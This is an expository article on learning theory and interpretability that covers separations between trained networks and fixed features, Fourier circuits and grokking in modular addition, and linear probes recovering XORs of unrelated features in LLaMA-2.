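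Their measure of what linear models can do is dimension complexity. For a class H of functions with values +1 and −1, it is the smallest p for which some map φ from inputs to p features has the following property. For every h in H there are weights w such that

h(x) = sign(w·φ(x)) for every input x.

All functions in the class share the same features, but each has its own weights, which can be arbitrarily large.

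*VALG* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the two precise questions. First, suppose stochastic gradient descent trains a fully connected ReLU network with S parameters for T steps, and the expected error is below 1/4 for every target and input distribution. Is the dimension complexity at most a universal constant times TS? The second question is about statistical query algorithms, which receive averages that are each off by at most a tolerance τ. If such an algorithm succeeds with q queries, is the dimension complexity at most a constant times q/τ²?

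Parities have dimension complexity exponential in the number of bits. A specially designed network can learn them under any distribution by simulating Gaussian elimination, but researchers do not expect ordinary networks to do so. Parities therefore leave the problem open for ordinary networks and training methods.

### An OR of ANDs

The class used in both answers has m blocks of m² input bits each, or m³ bits in total, where bits are 0 or 1 here. A literal is a bit or its negation, and a conjunction is true when all of its literals are true. Each block has one conjunction, and the label is +1 if at least one of the m conjunctions is true and −1 otherwise. The learner knows which bits are in each block but not which literals are in each conjunction.

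For m = 2 there are eight bits in two blocks of four. One function in the class is

(x₁ AND NOT x₃) OR (x₆ AND x₇).

On the input 1010 0110, the first conjunction is false because x₃ is 1, but the second is true, so the label is +1. Changing x₇ to 0 makes the label −1. Each bit can appear in a conjunction as it is, negated or not at all, which gives 3⁴ = 81 conjunctions per block. The empty conjunction is always true, so including it makes the label +1 on every input. The class therefore contains 80² + 1 = 6,401 different functions.

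A linear readout on the raw bits can compute a single conjunction by testing whether the number of true literals reaches its maximum, but it cannot compute the OR of the two conjunctions in the example. Let a, b, c and d be the values of the four literals, so that the label is +1 when ab or cd equals 1. The combinations 1100 and 0011 have the label +1, while 1010 and 0101 have the label −1. Both pairs add up to 1111, so any linear score has the same total on each pair. The score therefore cannot be positive on both members of the first pair and negative on both members of the second.

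A linear rule can still come close. Predicting +1 when 2a + 2b + c + d is at least 4 gives the right label on 15 of the 16 combinations, all except 0011, so its accuracy on fair bits is 94 percent. If only the four combinations in the two pairs occur, with equal probability, no linear rule on these literals can exceed 75 percent accuracy.

For large m, the lower bound comes from a 2010 theorem by Alexander Razborov and Alexander Sherstov. The labels form a table with one row per function and one column per input. If p features represent the class, the readout scores w·φ(x) form a table with the same signs as the labels and a rank of at most p. Razborov and Sherstov proved that any table with these signs has a rank of at least 2^(cm), for some constant c > 0. The dimension complexity is therefore at least 2^(cm).

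### Learning from statistical queries

*A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, September 2026) answered the question about statistical queries. Its algorithm starts by finding a single conjunction that predicts the label slightly better than chance. If one label is clearly more common than the other, always predicting that label is already better than chance, so assume the two are about equally common. At least one of the m conjunctions is true whenever the label is +1, so some conjunction is true on at least 1/(3m) of the inputs, and it is never true when the label is −1. Predicting +1 when this conjunction is true and −1 otherwise is therefore correct with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(5m).

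Patel finds a predictor that is nearly as good with a 2025 algorithm by Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Lisheng Ren, which learns the best conjunction for labels that no conjunction fits perfectly. On N bits, the algorithm needs about 2^(N^(1/3)) queries, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A block has N = m² bits, so the exponent is m^(2/3). Boosting, which combines many weak predictors into an accurate one, then reduces the error to 0.01.

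The number of queries and the inverse of the tolerance are both at most 2^(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is far below 2^(cm) for large m. To make both polynomial in n, Patel lets the label depend on only about (log n)^(9/2) of n bits. The dimension complexity is then roughly n^√(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial.

### A network that learns to count violations

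Patel's algorithm is not a neural network, but *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026), published the following month, proves a similar result for a two-layer ReLU network. Each hidden unit receives all the literals of one block, so exactly m² of its 2m² inputs are 1. One readout combines the units from all blocks.

Training has two stages. The first is a single gradient step on the hidden layer, using a batch whose size is of order (m/ε)⁴, where ε is the allowed error. The step uses only the sign of each gradient, so every hidden weight and offset moves by 1 or not at all. While computing the gradient, the algorithm adds independent Gaussian noise to each unit's offset on each example, so some units respond to only a few examples.

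Take a unit with a positive output weight that responds only to a few examples labelled +1. The step raises its weight on every literal that is true in at least one of these examples. Let Z be the set of literals that are false in all of them. Since every input has exactly m² true literals per block, the unit's total input after the step is

constant − (number of true literals in Z) + a small random term.

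In the tiny example, suppose the unit responded to two examples whose first blocks are 1100 and 1001, both of which satisfy x₁ AND NOT x₃. The only literals false in both are NOT x₁ and x₃, so the unit now counts how many requirements of the conjunction an input violates. With 1100 alone, Z would also contain NOT x₂ and x₄, which are irrelevant to the conjunction.

In general, if all the chosen examples satisfy the conjunction, Z contains every violation and some irrelevant literals. Barzilai shows that a small set of examples is enough under any input distribution. If another example in the batch satisfies the conjunction but has more than r true literals in Z, adding it to the chosen examples removes more than r literals from Z. This can happen at most 2m²/r times. Afterwards, inputs that satisfy the conjunction rarely have more than r true literals in Z.

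The second stage keeps the hidden layer fixed and trains the readout by stochastic gradient descent, which is a convex problem. A good readout exists because combinations of counters with different offsets can cut off inputs whose count exceeds r. The small random weights left over from the start supply a polynomial of the number of violations. This polynomial equals 1 when there are no violations and is close to 0 when there are between 1 and r. Its degree is about √r. The result approximates each conjunction by a function fᵢ with values near 0 or 1, and

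−1 + 2(f₁ + … + f_m)

is close to −1 if no conjunction is true and at least about 1 otherwise.

The choice of r involves a trade-off. A unit that responds to one particular set of m²/r examples is rare, so the network needs a width exponential in m²/r to contain enough of them. The polynomial requires a width exponential in √r. Setting the two exponents equal gives r = m^(4/3), and both are then m^(2/3). The full bound on training time is

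exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))),

compared with a dimension complexity of at least 2^(cm). For a large enough time budget R, Barzilai obtains a class that the network learns within R steps of computation, while its dimension complexity is at least R raised to a multiple of (log R)^(1/3).

With ε = 0.1 and every constant set to 1, the bound on training time falls below 2^m only when m exceeds 300 million, which means more than 10²⁵ input bits. The network's wiring already reflects the blocks, whereas the precise question specified a fully connected network trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Barzilai regards the algorithm as natural and the open problem as settled, but leaves open whether ordinary gradient descent without added noise could achieve a similar separation.

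### Approximating most functions in a class

An earlier result seems to suggest the opposite. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) shows that if gradient descent with T steps and S parameters learns a class of functions to small error under every input distribution, then random features can approximate most functions in the class. The number of features is polynomial in TS/c², where c is the precision to which the algorithm rounds its gradients. "Most" is measured under a prior, which can be any probability distribution over the functions.

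The rounding must be at least as coarse as the sampling noise in a batch. If the precision is finer than 1/(8b) for batches of b examples, gradient descent on a specially built network can simulate any learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, and the theorem would be false for parities. Karchmer and Malach see their result mainly as a limit on distribution-free learning, since random features can express so little.

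The proof uses functions from the class as features. To predict an unknown target f on an input z, draw another function g from the prior and one labelled example (x, f(x)), and output

g(z) · g(x) · f(x).

This feature equals g(z) if f and g agree on x, and −g(z) otherwise. Its average advantage over chance is small but at least of order 1/s⁸, where s is the class's statistical query dimension. This is the largest number s such that, under some input distribution, the class contains s functions whose pairwise correlations are at most 1/s. Boosting then combines about s²⁴ such features into an accurate predictor, which means 10²⁴ features for s = 10, ignoring constants.

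Apart from their sign, these features are other members of the class. For an OR of ANDs, they would be other ORs of ANDs, which an untrained network might not contain. In the formal theorem, the distribution of features is also fixed before the target and the input distribution. But boosting draws each new feature after giving more weight to the inputs that earlier features misclassified. Those weights depend on the target's labels, so the construction may not produce features fixed in advance.

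Even if the theorem holds in full, it is compatible with the separations of 2026. Patel's algorithm implies that the statistical query dimension of the class of ORs of ANDs is at most 2^(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Raising this to the 24th power only multiplies the exponent by 24, so the number of features needed to approximate most functions in the class is still far below 2^(cm) for large m. The lower bound of 2^(cm) applies to representing every function correctly on every input, and a few exceptional functions or inputs can account for the difference.

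### Exact representation and probe scores

Dimension complexity alone implies little about probe scores. Suppose p fixed features cannot represent some label exactly. Then, by a standard result in convex geometry, there is a set of at most p + 1 inputs on which every choice of readout weights makes at least one mistake, counting a score of 0 as a mistake. Under the uniform distribution on these inputs, the error is at least 1/(p + 1). With a million features, the guaranteed error is only about one in a million, and the guarantee applies only to inputs chosen to make those features fail.

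An AI theorem-proving system built by Zhang and colleagues produced a partial result with a similar threshold. The result applies to two-layer ReLU networks without offsets, and to targets on n bits whose label changes sign when every bit is flipped. If such a network learns a class of these targets under every distribution with an error below 1/(2(n + 1)), a linear readout on the raw bits can represent every target in the class exactly. For large n, this threshold is far below an error of a few percent, which most probe experiments would count as a success.

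On fair bits, the ORs of ANDs are also much easier to approximate than their dimension complexity suggests. A conjunction of 14 literals is true on one input in 16,384. With m = 100, removing every conjunction of 14 or more literals therefore changes the label on at most about 0.6 percent of inputs. The remaining conjunctions are polynomials of degree at most 13. For a fixed error, conjunctions of up to about log₂ m literals are enough. There are roughly m^(2 log₂ m) such conjunctions, far fewer than 2^(cm) when m is large.

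A probe score concerns one label on one distribution of inputs, with some errors allowed. Among formal measures, the approximate measure of Kamath and colleagues comes closest to this when applied to a single input distribution, and the ceilings on R² for parities and high-degree polynomials are of this kind. The theorems of Patel and Barzilai don't imply a comparable ceiling for ORs of ANDs, so a claim that random features cannot predict such a label would have to be based on an untrained baseline measured on the same inputs.

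## Modular addition

In modular addition, a model receives two symbols, a and b, which stand for whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and predicts the remainder when their sum is divided by p. For example, with p = 5, 3 + 4 gives 2. For p = 2 the task is XOR, and for larger p it still resembles parity, because knowing only one of the numbers gives no information about the answer. Kernel methods need a constant fraction of all p² pairs to learn the task, while trained networks can learn it from a smaller fraction by representing the numbers as points on circles. However, many of the weights in such a network can stay at their random initial values, which complicates the choice of an untrained baseline.

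### A parity with more than two values

Researchers usually give the network each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in that number's position and 0s elsewhere. For p = 3, the pair (1, 2) becomes 010 001. This encoding contains no information about order, so 1 is no closer to 2 than to any other number.

The full table for p = 3 is small.

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
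| a = 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| a = 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Every answer appears once in each row and column of the addition table, so if a is known and b is random, all three answers are equally likely. A linear readout of the one-hot vectors can only add a score for a to a score for b, so its R² for any particular answer is 0.

The link with parity is clearer if each number a is an angle of 2πa/p. For p = 2 the angles are 0 and 180 degrees, with cosines +1 and −1 and sines of 0. The cosine of the summed angle is then the product of the two cosines, which is the parity of two bits. For larger p the sines matter too, and

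cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Modular addition is a quadratic function of the inputs' positions on the circle. The learner has to find out how the symbols are arranged, but not which inputs are relevant, as it would in a sparse parity, because both always are.

### The symmetry argument

Suppose we rename the symbols for a, b and the answer in the addition table mod p. A network with one-hot inputs and independent random starting weights treats all symbols alike, so on average it learns the renamed task exactly as well as the original. The original task is therefore as hard for the network as the average renamed table. Renaming produces 12 different tables for p = 3 and 17,280 for p = 5.

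One fixed set of features cannot fit all of these tables well. Functions of a and b that average 0 over every row and every column form a space of (p − 1)² dimensions. The label "the answer is c", minus its average, lies in this space, and renaming spreads it evenly over all the dimensions. For N random features that treat the symbols in each position alike,

expected R² ≤ N/(p − 1)².

This does not restrict the case p = 2, since a single feature can equal the XOR. With p = 113, the ceiling for 512 features is 0.04. This ceiling roughly doubles if the network uses the same random vectors for a symbol in both positions, as transformers do.

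Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, prove a similar limit on the number of training examples. It covers every kernel method that treats the symbols alike, including the lazy version of an ordinary network. Written in terms of R², their inequality for n training pairs is

expected R² ≤ (n/p²) · e^(2/(p−1)) / (1 − 1/p).

When p = 113 and the training set contains 30 percent of the pairs, a kernel method can score at most about 0.31. A method that memorized the training pairs and output the average for all others would score 0.30, so a kernel method can learn almost nothing about the remaining pairs.

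Like the result for parities, this one concerns squared error, so it does not rule out accurate classification. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit holds for accuracy but do not prove it.

### How many examples a trained network needs

The same paper gives upper bounds for two versions of the task, using networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. In the first version, the network receives a, b and c and predicts whether c is the modular sum of a and b. In the second, it receives only a and b and predicts their modular sum. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

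| Version | Possible examples | Needed by kernel methods | Enough for suitable trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a triple | p³ | p³ | p² |
| Choose an answer | p² | p² | p^(5/3) |

"Suitable" covers several assumptions. The hidden layer needs at least 8p units, and its width must also stay proportional to p if the network chooses among answers. The network must fit all its training examples. If it judges triples, its largest weight must be within a constant factor of the smallest value that allows such a fit. If it chooses among answers, its margin, the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score, must be large relative to its largest weight.

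Mohamadi and colleagues construct networks that meet these conditions, but they do not prove that gradient descent finds one. In their experiments, gradient descent with a tiny penalty on the largest weight generalized, and the largest weight did not grow with p. For the version with a choice of answers, they used 2p^(5/3) pairs, which for p = 113 would be about 5,300 of the 12,769 pairs. The advantage over kernel methods grows slowly with p, because the share of pairs that suffices shrinks only in proportion to 1/p^(1/3). This version also compares a lower bound on squared error with an upper bound on misclassification, so the separation is less clean than the one for triples, where both bounds use squared error.

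### Numbers on circles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds. They used p = 113, trained on 30 percent of the pairs and tested on the rest. The network's embedding, a table with one trained vector for each symbol, places the number a at the points

cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)

for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. The later layers multiply these coordinates to obtain the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The output layer then gives each candidate answer c a score close to a weighted sum of

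cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

over the frequencies. Each of these cosines reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. For p = 5 and k = 1, the number 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. Their sum, 504 degrees, is one full turn plus 144, the angle of the number 2.

Using several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out more. With one frequency and p = 113, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

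A hidden layer can perform the multiplication by squaring its inputs. Suppose a unit receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where w is 2πk/p and the shifts φ and ψ vary from unit to unit. Squaring this sum produces the product of the two cosines, which contains cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ), along with several unwanted terms. If the unit's output weight for the answer c is cos(wc + φ + ψ), averaging over many units leaves only a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)). *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) describes this cancellation in such a network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the result as a majority vote among units with aligned shifts.

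The evidence for the transformer's algorithm comes from its weights, its activations and interventions on it. The matrix that turns its 512 hidden activations into scores has almost all its weight in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues projected the activations onto these directions, the cosines and sines of the summed angles explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variance. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. These interventions test whether the network uses the frequencies, since a representation can be easy to read out even if the network doesn't use it.

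A linear probe for the cosine of one of these summed angles should therefore reach an R² of at least about 0.93 on the trained network. On 512 activations of the same transformer with random weights, the expected R² is at most about 0.08. This difference is too large to attribute to the probe.

### Choosing the label for a probe

A probe can miss such a representation if its label is poorly chosen. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found one-layer transformers using three to eight frequencies, while other work found about p/2, nearly all the possible frequencies, in networks without attention. A probe for a frequency that the network does not use may fail even though the network adds perfectly.

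Networks trained on modular multiplication also add angles, according to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), but each number's angle is set by its exponent. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 5, for instance, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so their product is 2⁵, which leaves a remainder of 2. When the analysis places each number on the circle according to its exponent, only a few frequencies remain. Earlier analyses found that the networks used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a less orderly algorithm, but the paper attributes that result to the choice of basis.

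Most of this work takes as given that Fourier frequencies suit the task. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) examines why gradient descent would find them, since training does not necessarily find every solution a network can represent. It tries to derive the selection of frequencies from the training distribution, using the leading terms of the gradient.

### Before the network generalizes

The transformer in Nanda and colleagues' experiment fitted its training pairs early, but its test accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 passes over the data. Its circles formed during this delay. When the researchers kept only the five final frequencies, the loss fell steadily, well before test accuracy rose. Accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed the parts of the network that had memorized the training pairs. A probe for the right frequency should therefore improve while the network still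 fails on new pairs.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme case. In ReLU networks trained on modular addition, the input weights come to resemble square waves, and the shifts follow the rule above: the output shift is the sum of the two input shifts. This pattern largely survived label noise heavy enough to prevent generalization. When the researchers extracted the shifts and built idealized networks from them, accuracy rose from 0.40 percent to 95.8 percent. The paper concludes that the correct algorithm was already present and that grokking only sharpens it. But the researchers also supplied the idealized networks' clean waves and structure. The experiment therefore shows that the shifts held most of the necessary information, but not that the original network could use it.

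Mohamadi and colleagues explain the delay as a switch out of lazy training. In their experiments, the kernel that describes the lazy network changed little until the network had fitted its training set, and then changed a lot. Smaller starting weights shortened or removed the delay. On this account, a probe applied when the network first reaches perfect training accuracy would find little more than random features.

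### Kernel machines that learn features

Kernel methods can also learn modular addition if their features can change. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used Recursive Feature Machines, which repeatedly rescale the inputs with averaged gradient outer products and refit a kernel. With p = 61, every fit had a training error of exactly zero. Test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss barely changed for about the first eight rounds, then accuracy rose quickly to 100 percent.

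This is consistent with the lower bound. The bound applies in the first round because the kernel treats all symbols alike. In later rounds the rescaling matrix depends on the labels, so the method as a whole is no longer a kernel method in the theorem's sense.

The matrix that the procedure learns has a recognizable form. In the block that links the symbols for a to those for b, each entry depends only on the difference between the two numbers, or only on their sum. For p = 3, such a block could be

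| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | r | s | t |
| a = 1 | t | r | s |
| a = 2 | s | t | r |

where r, s and t are any three numbers. Matrices of this kind are called circulant, and a Fourier transform diagonalizes them, which connects them with the circles in neural networks. The learned matrix approached this form at a nearly steady rate during the first ten rounds, including those in which test performance did not change.

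Mallinar and colleagues then gave an ordinary kernel method inputs transformed by a circulant matrix with random entries. The kernel method generalized even better than the machines that had to learn their features. Its features were fixed in advance, but they did not treat all symbols alike, because a circulant matrix contains the cyclic order of the numbers. The transformation also helped a neural network trained on 17.5 percent of the pairs, which reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred passes over the transformed data but not within 3,000 passes over the one-hot data.

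These results led Mallinar and colleagues to reject the switch out of lazy training as a general explanation of grokking, since the features in their kernel machines improved from the start. Their evidence on neural networks is more mixed. One measure of progress rose almost steadily from the beginning, but the approach to circulant form was delayed for addition and subtraction. Both sides agree that the features change before the model generalizes, but they disagree about how early the change begins. The answer may depend on the starting weights and on the measure. All of Mallinar and colleagues' measures of progress require either a fully trained model or knowledge of its solution, which makes it hard to choose a probe label in advance on a less familiar task.

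### Random transformers with trained embeddings

The circles do not require trained internal layers. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings and output layer of a two-layer transformer, about 204,000 of its 25 million parameters, and left the attention and feed-forward layers at their random initial values. With p = 199 and 95 percent of the pairs used for training, median test accuracy over ten runs was 100 percent.

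The table shows what happened when they trained fewer parts.

| Trained parts | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 47.9% | 0.4% |
| Embeddings only | 68.3% | 1.2% |
| Symbol embeddings and output layer | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give 0.5 percent accuracy. A network with only its output layer trained is a random-feature model, and here it memorized almost half of the training pairs but did not generalize to new ones. It reached this training accuracy even though its expected R² with 1,024 features is at most about 0.05.

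When the embeddings were trained too, they formed circles, as in fully trained networks, and the random layers did the multiplication. This fits the earlier results on degree and effective dimension. With five frequencies, the two numbers have 20 coordinates in total, a cosine and a sine for each number at each frequency. Polynomials of degree at most 2 in 20 variables form a space of 231 dimensions, compared with 12,769 for all functions of two numbers when p = 113. Therefore, random layers can compute the required products much more easily once the inputs lie on the circles.

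Zhong and Andreas found that the frozen transformer's activations were concentrated in few directions. Ten directions held 73 percent of the variance in its embeddings, compared with 42 percent in a fully trained transformer. The frozen transformer's accuracy depended on width. With 16 dimensions instead of 1,024, its test accuracy was 1.3 percent, while a fully trained one reached 97.2 percent.

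The frozen transformers also performed perfectly on three other tasks: adding ten-digit numbers, retrieving a value stored earlier in the input, and checking whether parentheses balance. They did much worse at memorizing arbitrary associations. At a width of 128, they stored 4.5 percent of about 262,000 associations, compared with 80.5 percent for a fully trained network.

An untrained baseline for such a network therefore depends on which parts are random. If all the weights are random, a large gap between the baseline and the trained network shows that training mattered somewhere, perhaps only in the embeddings. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the later layers tests whether those layers had to learn anything. On modular addition, this baseline could be high because the embeddings already contain the circles. A successful probe on a middle layer would then be poor evidence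 that the layer had learned to add the numbers, though it would be good evidence that the network had learned to arrange them in circles.

The baselines also differ between tasks. The random transformer scored 92.3 percent on balancing parentheses with only its output layer trained, so a high probe score on that task would be weak evidence of training in any part of the network.

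## XOR of two features in a language model

A network trained on modular addition needs the quantities that a probe recovers from it, but training can also make labels readable that a network has no evident use for. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, found that linear probes on a language model could recover the XOR of two unrelated properties of a sentence almost perfectly. After he scrambled the model's weights, probes could still recover the two properties but not their XOR. The model may have learned to represent this XOR, but several other explanations also fit the evidence.

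### Alice, Bob and "not"

The experiment grew out of a dispute about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a model's representation of truth without labelled examples. CCS pairs each question with two opposite answers and trains a probe to give opposite outputs for the two versions. Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind had added "banana" or "shed" at random to both versions of each question, and the CCS probe sometimes detected the added word instead of the correct answer. A probe that detected only "banana" would give both versions the same output, which CCS penalizes. The XOR of "the text contains banana" and "the proposed answer is false" differs between the two versions, so Shah argued that a linear probe must be able to read this XOR from the model.

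Marks doubted this and tried to disprove it. He used LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model from Meta, and a set of true and false statements about cities, each with a negated version. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, using the same name for a statement and its negation.

| Statement | Alice | "not" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob: The city of Calgary is in Canada. | no | no | no |
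| Bob: The city of Shanghai is not in Mexico. | no | yes | yes |
| Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand. | yes | no | yes |
| Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy. | yes | yes | no |

The data consisted of 1,500 statements and 1,500 negations. The linear probes were logistic regressions trained on 80 percent of the data and tested on the rest. Their inputs were the model's 5,120 activations at layer 14 on the final full stop. With 5,120 inputs and 2,400 training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of training labels, so only its accuracy on the 600 test examples is informative.

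The accuracy for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" was close to perfect on those statements. It was also close to perfect when he moved the names to the end, and when he used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". He knew of no reason for the model to compute any of these XORs.

A further test removed the linear signal for "not". Write a = +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob, and b = +1 if the statement contains "not" and −1 otherwise. The average activations for the four combinations are four vectors, and any four vectors fit the formula

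h(a, b) = m + a·v₁ + b·v₂ + ab·v₃.

The product ab is the XOR, up to sign. Its vector v₃ is a quarter of h(+1, +1) + h(−1, −1) − h(+1, −1) − h(−1, +1). Marks subtracted the negated statements' average activations from the activations of each negated statement, and did the same for the statements without negation. This removes m and b·v₂ but leaves a·v₁ + ab·v₃, because each group contains as many statements by Alice as by Bob. A linear probe could no longer detect "not" accurately, but it could still detect the XOR of "Alice" and "not". The model's activations therefore had a component for the XOR itself.

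### The 75 percent floor

If two properties are independent and each holds for half of the inputs, a probe can reach 75 percent accuracy on their XOR without any such component by predicting their OR. The OR differs from the XOR only when both properties hold, which is a quarter of the cases. A threshold on a weighted sum of the two properties can't do better than 75 percent, because it always gets at least one of the four combinations wrong.

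A fitted probe may well do worse. As with other parities of fair bits, the best linear predictor from the separate properties has an R² of 0. Logistic regression has the same problem, because its loss on four equally common combinations is lowest when all the weights are 0. Small imbalances in the training data then determine the probe's weights, and it may get one, two or three of the four combinations right. A score close to 100 percent is therefore strong evidence that the activations contain an XOR signal, but a score below 75 percent is little evidence either way.

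The accuracy floor changes if the properties are rare or hard to read. If each property holds independently for 5 percent of the inputs, both hold for only 0.25 percent, so using OR to predict XOR is 99.75 percent accurate. If a probe can read one property perfectly but the other with only 90 percent accuracy, the accuracy of this shortcut on balanced data falls to 70 percent, because it is right 90 percent of the time when the first property is absent and half the time when that property is present.

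### Results in other models

In a reply to the post, another researcher reported weaker results from an unnamed internal model, using a random sample of 100,000 Amazon product reviews. The two properties were the name and whether the review was positive. Probes for the separate properties exceeded 90 percent accuracy, but probes for their XOR reached at most 75 percent, depending on the layer. The researcher expressed low confidence in these results. Because the probes for the separate properties were imperfect, the true floor may have been a little below 75 percent, so the results are consistent with a weak XOR signal but not with the near-perfect one in LLaMA-2.

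Another reply described tests on Pythia-70m, a much smaller model with public checkpoints from different stages of training. The probe's accuracy exceeded 75 percent only at the last layer of the checkpoint saved after 16,000 steps.

No one appears to have published a direct replication on a large language model. The closest later work, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026), used related labels to compare linear and quadratic probes on Pythia models of several sizes. The quadratic probe multiplies two linear functions of the activations and adds a linear function. On a task about agreement between tokens, its AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one) was 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than that of linear probes. Linear probes therefore missed much of this relation between tokens, which is evidence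 against the idea that language models make every such relation linearly readable.

A quadratic probe's success on an XOR would be much weaker evidence about the model, because the probe can multiply the two signals itself if the activations contain separate directions for the two properties.

### Scrambling the weights

The XOR signal could be due to chance. A deep network applies many nonlinear functions to mixtures of its inputs, so some combination of its thousands of activations might happen to separate the XOR. To test this, Marks shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight arrays along their last dimension. This erases what the model learned but keeps basic statistics such as the typical size of its weights.

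Probes could still distinguish Alice from Bob and detect "not" in the scrambled model. This is unsurprising because a given word starts from the same vector wherever it appears, even when that vector is random. The probe for the XOR of these two features reached at most 75 percent accuracy. Probes could not detect whether the statements were true, as expected of a model with no knowledge of geography.

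Some accuracies in the first version of this control were well below 50 percent. Marks attributed them to splitting a small, balanced dataset. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true and five false. If the eight in the training set include all five true ones, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that learned to associate India with truth would get both wrong.

The pairs of statements and negations may have added to the problem. If the training set contains a statement and the test set contains its negation, the two mention the same places but have opposite truth values. They also have opposite labels for the XOR of "Alice" and "not", because they share a name and only one contains "not". A probe that memorized the places would therefore do worse than chance on either label. This overlap cannot explain the near-perfect XOR scores in the trained model, because it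 would lower them.

Marks then ran a larger test with 10,000 inputs. Each consisted of random text generated by a LLaMA model, then either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, then "true" or "false", and finally "banana" or "shed". He used the test to check that scores far below 50 percent do not arise with more data. The probe did surprisingly badly at telling "true" from "false", apparently in the scrambled model, perhaps because the activations came from the word that followed. If one of the two properties is hard to read, a failure to read their XOR is weak evidence against chance mixing. Marks thought a better test would use properties that do not depend on single words and are clearly readable in both models.

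### Chance mixing with stronger features

The scrambled model shows that random weights are not sufficient in this network, but it does not rule out chance mixing in a trained one, where the signals for the two properties may be much stronger. If each property changes the activations by a small fraction δ of their usual size, the interaction between the two in a smooth network is typically of order δ². Strengthening each signal from 1 percent to 10 percent would then make the interaction 100 times as large.

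Fabien Roger tested a version of this idea in a reply to the post. He fed vectors of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU networks in sequence, with skip connections, which add each network's input to its output. A linear probe could recover the XOR of two bits when the input vector consisted of many copies of a shorter vector, but not when every entry was a separate bit. Roger noted that transformers often represent information redundantly, but perhaps not to the extent his random networks required.

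His result agrees with the earlier theory of effective dimension. With 1,000 random features and an input of 1,000 independent bits, there are 499,500 pairs of bits, and the expected R² for the XOR of any given pair is at most 0.002. If the input is 50 copies of 20 bits, there are only 190 pairs, and the counting bound no longer restricts the probe. Training could make XORs readable in the same way, by giving a few properties a large share of the variation in the activations while the later weights mix them more or less arbitrarily.

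*What Causes Polysemanticity?* finds that a unit can come to respond to several unrelated features even when the network has enough units to represent each feature separately. Random starting weights sometimes assign two features to the same unit, and regularization or noise during training can preserve the overlap. Such a unit could plausibly produce an incidental XOR signal, since its nonlinear response to one feature depends on the other.

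### Interference between features

Another explanation in the replies is that the model computes each property slightly differently when the other is present. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier tokens, could cause this. Each head's attention weights add up to 1, so attention to "not" leaves less for the name.

Suppose one head gives the name half of its attention when "not" is absent and a third when it is present. It writes the signal a/2 or a/3 along one direction, where a is +1 for Alice and −1 for Bob. A second head ignores "not" and always writes a along another direction. A probe can subtract 5/12 of the second signal from the first, which gives

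a/2 − 5a/12 = a/12 without "not", and
a/3 − 5a/12 = −a/12 with it.

The sign of the result depends on the name and reverses when "not" is present, so it equals the XOR up to sign. The first head alone could not provide the XOR, because the sign of its signal depends only on the name. In this example, no part of the model is dedicated to computing an XOR. The XOR signal is a fifth of the average size of the name signal in the first head.

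Shah expected incidental signals of this kind to weaken as more properties enter the XOR. Interference among three properties requires the effect of one on another to depend on the third, and that dependence is probably weaker. His argument would explain why two-way XORs might be easy to find without implying that the model contains every XOR of three or more properties. The XOR experiments on LLaMA-2 did not include three-way XORs.

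### By-products of useful computation

The explanation to which Marks gave the most weight involves other features that the model has reason to compute. If a and b are now 0 or 1, then

XOR(a, b) = a + b − 2·AND(a, b).

A linear probe that can read both properties and their AND can therefore read their XOR. An AND may well be useful to the model, as when the first name Michael and the surname Jordan together identify a famous person. The AND of "Alice" and "not" has no such meaning, but many useful features might each be weakly correlated with it, and a probe could add up their signals. Marks still found this explanation surprising, because near-perfect accuracy would need either many such features or a few with very little noise.

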